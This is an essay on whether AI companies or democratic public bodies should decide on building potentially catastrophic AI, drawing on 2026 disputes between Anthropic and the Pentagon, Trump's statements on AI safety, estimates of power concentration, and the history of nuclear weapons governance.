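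Abiri describes a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to determine the principles that govern how AI behaves. He had already used the term in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), along with "opacity deficit", which means that people cannot see the reasoning behind an AI's decisions. Publishing the principles reduces the opacity deficit but does not create a democratic body with authority over them.

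In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI. The resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment. Lazar and Pascal object more fundamentally that whoever invites input still decides which questions are open. The participants had no say in whether Anthropic should build Claude's successor.

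In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri credits the company for resisting, but argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should settle such questions, and that the answer should not depend on one chief executive's courage.

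*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. This is different from actually having the right to exercise power. People might trust a company that has no right to decide for them, so a company cannot gain that right merely by becoming popular.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, but he was back within days. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas say they think the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy, meaning the authority to issue binding orders. Four people had made a decision that mattered to the whole world and explained it only vaguely. Landemore and Tasioulas want citizens' assemblies to hold AI companies to account.

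Their diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it lost largely because staff and investors wanted him back. It might have won more support if it had been required to give its reasons in public. Altman had once described a more ambitious plan. According to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, he said in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, but OpenAI never carried this out.

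Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, say that a company may strengthen democratic values by being open and accountable, but may decide on others' behalf only if voters or an elected body have authorised it to. Some private organisations have such a mandate. For example, the Geneva Conventions give the Red Cross the job of monitoring humanitarian law.

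### Customers and precedents

A defender of the companies might say that people consent by buying, since nobody has to subscribe to ChatGPT and subscribers can leave. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) partly agree in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. An AI assistant that refuses to buy you meat does not coerce you, any more than a vegan supermarket does, as long as you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop yourself. It would be different if everyone had to shop through that assistant.

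This argument is convincing for a product's features but not for a catastrophe, because customers cannot escape the risk by switching to a rival company. People who never use AI share the danger, just as Hansson's factory neighbours share the pollution from a product they do not buy. Even paying customers have agreed only to use today's model, and they probably know nothing about the next training run. Sales do show that people value the benefits, which matters under Hansson's rule.

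Another objection is that no electorate approved the printing press, the car or the internet, and we would probably be poorer if every important invention had needed a vote. But people may have had a right to a say even though nobody asked them. Besides, early cars could kill only a few people at a time, so legislatures could watch what happened and then bring in speed limits and driving tests. After an irreversible catastrophe, it may be too late to make rules. This argument justifies public control in advance only where a catastrophe is plausible, not for every technology that might transform society, so it supports less than Lazar and Pascal want.

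### Foreigners and future people

An American vote on AI would leave out about 95% of the world's population. Goodin's principle calls for a global vote, but no institution could hold one. Erman and Furendal add that existing global institutions are not very democratic, because citizens find it hard to follow or influence decisions made so far from their daily lives.

All this counts even more against leaving the decision to a company, whose leaders answer to no electorate. Moving the decision to a national legislature would give millions of people a say, and almost nobody would lose one. Foreigners could also have some influence without a vote. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak at the United Nations, and laws that require decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people. Several governments could also decide together. In September 2026 Amodei told CBS that he would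 favour "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, since a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company.

Future people cannot vote on a risk or consent to it. Hansson's rule can still protect them to some extent, because we can judge without asking them whether a risk is fair to them and works to their advantage. But today's voters may be as willing as any company to gamble with their descendants' lives, and letting the public decide does not solve that problem.

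### Would experts decide better?

Steingrüber and Baum examine whether experts or the people affected should choose an AI system's values. Many of the same arguments apply to the separate question of whether to build the system.

One argument for letting the public decide is that a large group can judge better than its individual members. In Condorcet's jury theorem, people vote independently between a right and a wrong answer, and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. For example, if each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

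The theorem does little to support letting the public decide. Voters read the same news, so their judgements are not independent, and most of them may well be wrong on a technical question about AI. Steingrüber and Baum point out that a panel of experts could use the theorem too. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is uncertain for questions of value.

Supporters of democracy can argue instead that reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove theirs correct, so nobody may force their values on people who have had no say. Steingrüber and Baum reply that any democratic procedure already assumes some values, such as equal votes, which some people might reject, and that voting on the voting rules raises the same problem again. They add that experts could also avoid forcing values on anyone by ensuring that people can choose among several AIs with different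 values. They conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining the two.

The second of these replies doesn't work when the question is whether to build a potentially catastrophic technology, because people can't escape the risk the way they can switch to an assistant with different values. The case for a public say is therefore stronger here than in the debate that Steingrüber and Baum describe.

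A reasonable way to combine the two is to let experts estimate the chance of disaster and let the public, or its representatives, decide how much of a chance to accept. Jones's models showed that the acceptable chance depends on people's values, and someone can know how to train an AI model without knowing which values are right. However, Hansson notes that experts sometimes make mistakes, and that this possibility may be the largest part of the risk for everyone else. The public therefore also has to decide which experts to trust, and how far.

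### Which public, which decisions and what procedure?

The four arguments support a claim to public authority over some decisions, but they do not justify giving each person a veto or holding a vote on every invention. If a technology could plausibly cause a catastrophe, being skilful, careful or open does not give a company the right to decide alone, and some public body should be able to refuse permission.

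The arguments leave open whether that body should answer to the citizens of the country where the company is based, the citizens of several democracies, or everyone. Goodin's principle favours answering to everyone, but only national governments can currently enforce much.

They also do not settle which decisions it should control. Controlling only release would have missed the cryptography findings, but requiring a public body to approve every experiment would stop a great deal of harmless research.

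All four arguments are also compatible with several procedures. A legislature could decide directly, delegate the decision to a regulator, or agree on a treaty with other countries. Or it could consider the matter and leave most decisions to the companies, provided that the arrangement was fair to the people at risk and the legislature could reverse it.

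## What is the case for leaving the decision with companies?

The public can have a right to control a decision and still be wise to leave it in private hands. Most democracies let newspapers decide what to print, for example, even though the results affect everyone. Defenders of private decision-making take a similar view of new technology, arguing that people benefit most when inventors need no permission and that officials know too little to judge. They add that if a careful company stops developing a technology, it only makes room for a careless one, and that governments may abuse any power they gain.

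### Innovation without permission

In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that society should allow experiments with new technologies by default. In his view, anyone who wants to stop one must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society can deal with other problems as they come up. The precautionary principle, which Thierer opposes, puts the burden of proof on the innovator instead.

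Thierer's main example is the internet. In the 1990s the United States let people start online businesses without a licence, and many of the world's most successful internet companies grew up there. An official in 1995 probably couldn't have predicted which of them deserved approval. Regulators also have an incentive to be too cautious, because people blame them for approving a product that kills but rarely notice when they delay one that saves lives. If an AI model would help to find a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, delaying the model by six months would mean 50,000 more deaths, and nobody could identify the people who would have been saved. Innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, on Nordhaus's estimate, so the public loses the most from such delays.

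This is a good argument for leaving most uses of AI alone, such as a tutoring app or a program that schedules hospital appointments. If one goes wrong, people can see the harm and fix it. But Thierer makes an exception for serious harm, and frontier developers warn that their technology could cause human extinction. It's odd to demand more proof from outsiders when the companies hold most of the evidence. Requiring conclusive proof before acting also offers no protection if the only such proof is the catastrophe itself.

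### Who knows enough to decide?

Companies know far more than officials about how their models work. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can never gather all the knowledge scattered among the people they direct, and critics of regulation say the same of regulators. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) accepts that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated tradeoffs, so their rules can be burdensome and still not work.

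In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can easily change it but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For instance, when people understood what cars did to cities, they had already built suburbs where people needed cars to get around.

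Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. By June 2026 Amodei had concluded that the risks were clear enough for binding rules, partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview.

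Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg (2026) in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*, argued that regulation can only benefit the large laboratories, because they can afford the safety teams, lawyers and compliance staff. This is a good reason to be suspicious of rules that the leading companies write, but those companies might also be right about the danger.

The Collingridge dilemma doesn't favour companies over governments, because a company that trains a new model can't foresee all the model's effects either, and it has billions of dollars at stake in judging them favourably. Collingridge advised preferring choices that we can easily reverse if they turn out badly. That supports a relaxed approach to most products and a cautious approach to anything irreversible, whoever decides.

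Some of the companies' advantage in knowledge also comes from controlling who sees their models, and an outside examiner with the same access could learn much of what the staff know. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) argues that companies also strengthen their authority by how they describe the future. The paper compares essays that Altman and Amodei published in late 2024 and finds that both treat artificial general intelligence as inevitable and imply that their own companies are indispensable to making it go well. A close reading of two essays cannot show whether anyone believed them. A company that exaggerates its importance may still understand its models better than anyone else, but that is different from knowing how much risk other people should accept.

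### If a careful company stops

A company that takes safety seriously may fear that stopping would only let a less careful competitor take the lead. Anthropic has long given a version of this reason for building frontier models.

The argument can be correct. Suppose that only the first company to finish matters, and that a careful company in the lead would run a 5% chance of disaster, while a careless one would run a 10% chance. If the careful company stops, there is some probability r that a careless one takes its place. The chance of disaster is then 0.1 × r, so staying in the race is safer only if

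0.1 × r > 0.05

which means that r must be above one half. If the careless company is certain to take over, the careful company halves the risk by staying. If the technology is so difficult that nobody else is likely to manage it soon, the careful company is creating most of the danger itself.

These made-up numbers overstate the benefit of the careful company taking part, because they apply only if its presence keeps the careless one out. Usually both keep going. The careful company then helps only if it wins or if others copy its precautions, and it adds one more competitor to the race. Most companies also think of themselves as the careful one, so if five companies all reason this way, all five will stay in.

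Even where the argument works, it shows only that one company achieves little by stopping alone. That is a reason to make a rule for all of them. Hassabis and Amodei seemed to want this when they said they would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Companies may not be able to make such a rule themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that a lawsuit in September accused the four companies of illegally coordinating to slow development, at the possible expense of their paying subscribers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so they could slow down together. The administration's suspicion is understandable,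 since a slowdown designed by the leading companies could also protect them from newcomers. But if companies can't safely agree among themselves, a public authority has to make or approve the rule.

Foreign rivals are a harder problem, because no American law can stop a Chinese company. President Trump relies heavily on this argument. He says he does not want to give up America's edge over China (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also claimed that Chinese President Xi Jinping had recently announced that China would not hold AI back, but Trump did not say where Xi had announced it (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026).

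A country that is well ahead can pause briefly without losing its lead, so the strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead. It also depends on how the rival would respond, and a rival racing mainly because it fears falling behind might slow down too. Altman took the opposite view from Trump, writing in a post quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that companies would need the government's help with international coordination. This seems right, since OpenAI cannot sign a treaty with China or restrict exports of computer chips. Someone who worries mainly about foreign rivals therefore has a reason to want more government involvement.

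### Could a small group seize control?

The most serious argument for leaving the decision with companies is that governments are dangerous too. A state already has an army and police, and control over very powerful AI might let its leader rule without the cooperation of soldiers, officials and voters, who can now refuse it.

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), Stefan Torges of the research group Forethought estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, meaning that they can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove them. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, arrives this century. It also assumes that researchers solve the alignment problem in time, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

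Heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. Torges considers two routes most likely. In one, which he gives a 2–10% chance, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes involving a company leader add up to only about 8%. Torges explains that officials in a company's own government would notice its growing power and could step in.

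Torges's total is best read as one informed person's guess. He gave each route a range, based partly on gut feeling and partly on a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, then added up the midpoints. He says the total could reasonably be a few points lower, or about 25% if it included some less likely routes. The figures for nearly all the routes also depend on his estimate of a 70% chance that a country could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Lowering that estimate to 35% would cut most of the figures roughly in half.

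Even if Torges is roughly right that governments are the larger danger, companies should not necessarily be left alone. He rates company leaders as less dangerous largely because governments can stop them, so reducing a government's power over companies would make those leaders more dangerous. Leaving decisions to American companies also does nothing to restrain a foreign autocrat. Since a president and a company could seize power together, it matters a great deal that each remains able and willing to resist the other.

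### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic resisted the US government. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), but the two sides could not agree on how Claude could be used. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

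Both sides had respectable reasons. Anthropic thought these two uses were too dangerous to permit, even if legal. *Gods and demons*, an Open Forum article by David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, sums up the Pentagon's position as "You make it, and we'll decide how to use it". Wroe considers this defensible at the technology's present level, as long as the armed forces are under civilian democratic oversight. Unlike a supplier's chief executive, a president who misuses a weapon can lose office at an election.

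In February 2026, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down. Around the same time, OpenAI signed its own defence contract. Wroe found the deal confusing because OpenAI claimed to have the same safeguards that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic.

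The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of them (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

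On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

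Defenders of private control can fairly cite this dispute, in which a company refused to help with something it thought dangerous and its government punished it. If the government had owned Claude, only the staff could have refused. But Anthropic's refusal seems to have had a limited effect because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, as we would expect from the replacement argument. If OpenAI did get the same safeguards, Anthropic may have achieved more than it first appeared.

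The dispute was also about how the military could use an existing model. A company can have the right to refuse a customer but not the right to decide alone whether to build a dangerous technology. Similarly, a chemical company may refuse to supply an army but still needs permission to open a plant.

### A president who wanted to go faster

A government can be less cautious than the companies, as happened in the United States in September 2026, though most arguments for public control assume the opposite. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Two days later Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

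In another post that day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (quoted in Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*, 2026). He mocked Amodei as "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The post also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and ended, "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" (quoted in Raw Story, *'Traitors beware'*, 2026).

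The following Saturday, Trump claimed that liberals wanted the "decimation, or destruction, of AI" and promised he would "not stand by and let this happen". Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth* reports that he also announced an "AI Force" to look for "BAD" actors but did not explain what it would do.

This was intimidating, but not quite a threat to punish companies for slowing down, since Trump named no penalty. His line about criminal and regulatory power was partly an argument that new rules were unnecessary, and he directed his later promise at liberals. Still, an executive who had just called for a slowdown would have had reason to worry, especially at a company the Pentagon was already trying to blacklist.

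Trump also pressed Google over its plan to spend €13 billion on data centres in Finland, writing that he was "not happy" and wanted the company "to change their thinking", as Stan reports. On 29 September he promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, report that he also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

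A government can therefore push for more risk, and giving it the decision may make things worse while someone like Trump is in charge. Governments can also be inconsistent. The same administration had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to ABC News.

However, leaving the decision with companies did not protect them from the president. He could pressure them through his control of contracts, investigations and permits, powers he would have had with or without an AI regulator. A law could limit such pressure by giving the decision to an independent agency that had to apply published standards and defend its decisions in court.

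Giving the agency the power to stop projects but not to order them would also help. If it could make a company build a model or hand one over, it might become very powerful, but halting a training run gives it no AI of its own. Officials could still abuse the power to stop projects by using it against companies they dislike, so the courts would remain important.

### Companies, a national project or an alliance?

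Governments could go further and build the technology themselves. Altman wrote during the Pentagon dispute that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares private companies with a project run by one government and with a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would share the cost and the work. Belfield expected the largest training facilities to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if trends continued, which almost no one else could afford.

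He ranks the three on seven properties. The partnership comes first on five of them, the national project comes first on security, and private companies come first only on feasibility, because they already exist. He has no ranking for expertise, but his account of who holds the talent and equipment suggests one. On the four points that matter most for this decision, the order is roughly as follows, with 1 as the best:

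| | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Accountability | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Security | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Protection against abuse of power | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A few large companies have most of the chips, data and skilled people. A government could buy these companies, which Belfield thinks would cost trillions of dollars, or seize them, which would start a long legal and political fight. A partnership could instead pay them to take part. It could also draw on firms in allied countries, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, which dominate important stages of chip production.

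Companies answer mainly to their owners. A national government answers to its voters, but not to the foreigners it puts at risk. It may also hide its deliberations from voters, as American officials did when they debated the hydrogen bomb in secret. A partnership between governments would answer to voters in several countries, and Belfield expects such a large and expensive programme to force a public debate in each of them.

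Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. When he wrote, no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a hostile state's spies would be harder still. A national project could vet its staff and guard its buildings as strictly as a weapons laboratory does. A partnership would give more countries access, which would create more chances for leaks.

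The national project does worst on abuse of power, because one government would have both the technology and the army. A partnership spreads control, since allies who objected to a decision could withdraw their money and chips. But Belfield expects that the American government would still make the final decisions after consulting the others, which in September 2026 would have meant Trump. A partnership would also bring a head of government and the leading companies closer together, and Torges considers an alliance between those two one of the most likely ways for a small group to take over. Belfield's ranking on this point therefore seems too optimistic unless the allies have a real veto.

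The company that builds a technology doesn't also have to decide whether to build it. Belfield describes a system, less drastic than a national project, in which companies continue to train the models but first have to give the government evidence that a planned training run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear plant operators do. Regulators might later gain the power to refuse permission, as they already can for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. This would keep the companies' expertise without giving the government an AI of its own. It would protect against spies less well than a national project, so the companies would also need to meet much stricter security standards.

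## What does the history of nuclear weapons show?

The United States built its first nuclear weapons as a national project, but President Franklin Roosevelt decided to build them without any public debate. His administration formally began the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and put an army general, Leslie Groves, in charge. *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts that many of the scientists were Jewish refugees from the Nazis. Companies such as DuPont built and ran some of the plants, but only as contractors for the government, which owned the bomb.

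*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that virtually no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat, because they thought they were racing Hitler. In fact, Germany was not close to having a bomb.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller was already thinking about a much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. Teller's first rough equations suggested that this weapon might ignite the light elements in the Earth's crust. People also worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which is mostly nitrogen. If the air got hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too.

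For the fire to spread, each newly heated region would have to produce energy faster than it lost it. Better calculations that summer indicated this would not happen. A later report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that hot air always radiates energy away faster than fusion can supply it, even on very pessimistic assumptions. All three still thought more work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

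Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, later gave the impression that the question had been closer. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced this number. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". The number is also uncertain, since Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller.

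Bethe was probably right about the physics. But if Compton did say it, he thought a risk of about three in a million was acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. People would disagree about whether winning a world war justified that risk. Kent, writing about particle collider safety, calculated that a catastrophe risk would have to be below about one in a quadrillion (10^15) per year to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards. Compton's threshold is three billion times higher.

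The same few scientists had estimated the risk and decided, in secret, how much of it to accept. The public got a proper explanation only in March 1946, eight months after the first test. Bethe (1946) wrote that a bomb heats the surrounding air to about a million degrees, which is far cooler than the centre of a star, and that fusion is very slow even at the centre of a star.

### What the scientists won in 1946

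After the war, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. The War Department drafted the May-Johnson bill, which might have left the military in charge. According to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the bill set prison terms of up to ten years for breaching security.

The Nuclear Museum notes that most of the Manhattan Project's scientists opposed the bill. They wanted civilian control and the freedom to share their research again. They formed associations, wrote to Congress and talked to the press, and TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that their protests had flooded the House committee. President Harry Truman withdrew his support, and in December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that gave control to a civilian commission. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves objected that McMahon's bill was weak on security and gave the military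 too small a role. But Truman signed a version of it on 1 August 1946.

This was a victory for people with no formal power over the decision. But the government needed the scientists and the public regarded them as heroes, which are advantages few campaigners have. They also won less than they wanted. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, senators tightened the bill's secrecy rules.

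The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took three things out of private hands:

- **Material.** The government became the sole owner of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction.
- **Facilities.** It also owned nearly all the plants that could produce this material, though companies could run them under contract.
- **Information.** The Act treated knowledge of how to make bombs or fissile material as "restricted data", even if a private scientist discovered it.

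The new Atomic Energy Commission could stop a company from building a reactor, but no company could have built one on its own.

### Letting companies back in

In 1954 Congress rewrote the law to encourage peaceful uses of nuclear energy (Fenton, 2023, *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*). Companies could now own and run reactors with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, but the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years.

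Electricity companies still hesitated to build reactors, because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to buy that insurance, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped total liability at $560 million. Victims of the worst accident could have recovered about 8% of the property damage, which a study for the commission estimated that year might reach $7 billion.

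The cap helped the industry, but a bankrupt electricity company might have paid victims even less. The cap also meant that fear of lawsuits could do little to make companies careful, for the reasons Shavell later set out, so safety depended heavily on the licence. The commission that issued the licences also had the job of promoting nuclear power, until Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974.

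### The hydrogen bomb

By 1949 the United States had an elected president, a civilian commission and complete public ownership of nuclear weapons, but it then made one of the most dangerous decisions in its history almost entirely in secret.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In response, Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, called for an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and Teller, Senator McMahon and others lobbied for it. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war.

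The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years. It also warned that the bomb's power had no limit except the difficulty of delivering it, since adding more cheap fuel would make it bigger. All eight members present hoped the world could avoid developing it. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally, and wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They pointed out that existing methods could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

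Some scientists switched sides more than once. Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, and supported it again by 1947.

The commissioners sided with the committee by three to two, but the decision was Truman's. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed how Truman made it in The New York Review of Books. Truman appointed three officials to advise him, and they met as a group only twice before reporting. George Kennan, the State Department's senior adviser on the question, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had. When newspapers began to discuss the issue in January 1950, Truman hurried to decide before a public debate could force a decision on him.

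The final meeting, on 31 January, lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told Americans only that he had directed the commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he was given. If the United States had held back alone and the Soviet Union had gone ahead, no president could have survived the political damage. But nobody suggested a third option to Truman, which was to propose that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. Neither country could have been sure its design worked without a test, and each could have detected a large test by the other without inspectors. Fermi and Rabi had come close to suggesting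 this, but secrecy kept their idea from almost everyone who might have developed it.

The Soviet Union might well have refused, since Bundy found no evidence that Stalin hesitated to build the weapon. But asking would have carried little risk. The physicist Herbert York later calculated that the United States would have had time to catch up even if it had done nothing until the first Soviet test.

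State control is therefore not the same as democratic control. Voters had elected Truman, but they could not influence a decision they did not know he was making, and by the next election it was too late to reverse. Secrecy also made the decision worse, even judged by its own aims, because it kept a promising alternative from being considered. A law that moved decisions about AI from companies to officials would need to make those officials explain their decisions before acting, unless the explanation would itself reveal something dangerous.

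### Baby teeth and the test ban

Outsiders had more influence over nuclear testing, partly because they could measure its effects. In 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive fallout fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that atmospheric testing harmed people's health.

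In St Louis, a group of residents and scientists started the Baby Tooth Survey to measure how much fallout was entering children's bodies. Strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout, behaves like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and ends up in growing bones and teeth. The strontium in a baby tooth therefore reflects how much was in the child's diet. The survey asked parents to donate teeth that their children had shed, and gave each child a badge that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) reports that the survey had collected over 300,000 teeth by 1970.

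Children born in St Louis in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, according to Mangano, who runs a group that studies the teeth left over from the survey. The survey measured exposure and did not show that anyone had become ill. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a later government study, which tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

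The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and the Americans followed. Negotiators kept disagreeing about inspections. The Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites because an underground test can look like an earthquake, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the inspectors would be spies. In July 1963 he accepted a ban that covered only the atmosphere, space and the oceans, where countries could detect cheating from a distance. Negotiators in Moscow then finished the treaty in ten days.

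The historian Lawrence Wittner credits public pressure with both the 1958 halt and the 1963 treaty, according to the Wilson Center. He has some direct evidence. In 1961 he picketed the White House against new tests and assumed it was pointless. Years later, as New Politics' *An Intellectual Activist* recounts, he found an interview in which one of Kennedy's arms control officials recalled that public pressure, including the pickets, had delayed the tests.

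Burr and Montford put more weight on diplomacy. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop China from getting them. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet governments. The baby tooth survey probably mattered less than its admirers sometimes suggest. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, it may have contributed to Eisenhower's decision to halt testing, but he announced the halt in August 1958, before the survey began. The survey could have helped later, when one of its doctors testified to the Senate in favour of the treaty.

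Public pressure made governments want to be seen to end nuclear testing, and diplomacy enabled them to do so in 1963. The treaty's terms also reflected what the public could see, since it banned tests in the open but allowed them underground. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes how Kennedy won over the military by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests. The fallout largely stopped, the public lost interest, and the arms race continued with underground testing for three more decades.

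### The Freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed a "freeze" in which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how the idea spread through churches, unions and town meetings. Nearly a million people joined a rally in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on the freeze supported it, and polls found about 72% of Americans in favour.

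The campaign did not achieve a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected a similar one. President Ronald Reagan, who had claimed that "foreign agents" helped start the movement, won re-election easily in 1984.

Wittner argues that it succeeded anyway. Reagan began saying in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and in 1983 he told his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons if arms control remained a hot issue. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, met Western campaigners and said their ideas had influenced him. Other historians, such as Paul Lettow, stress that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons long before the Freeze.

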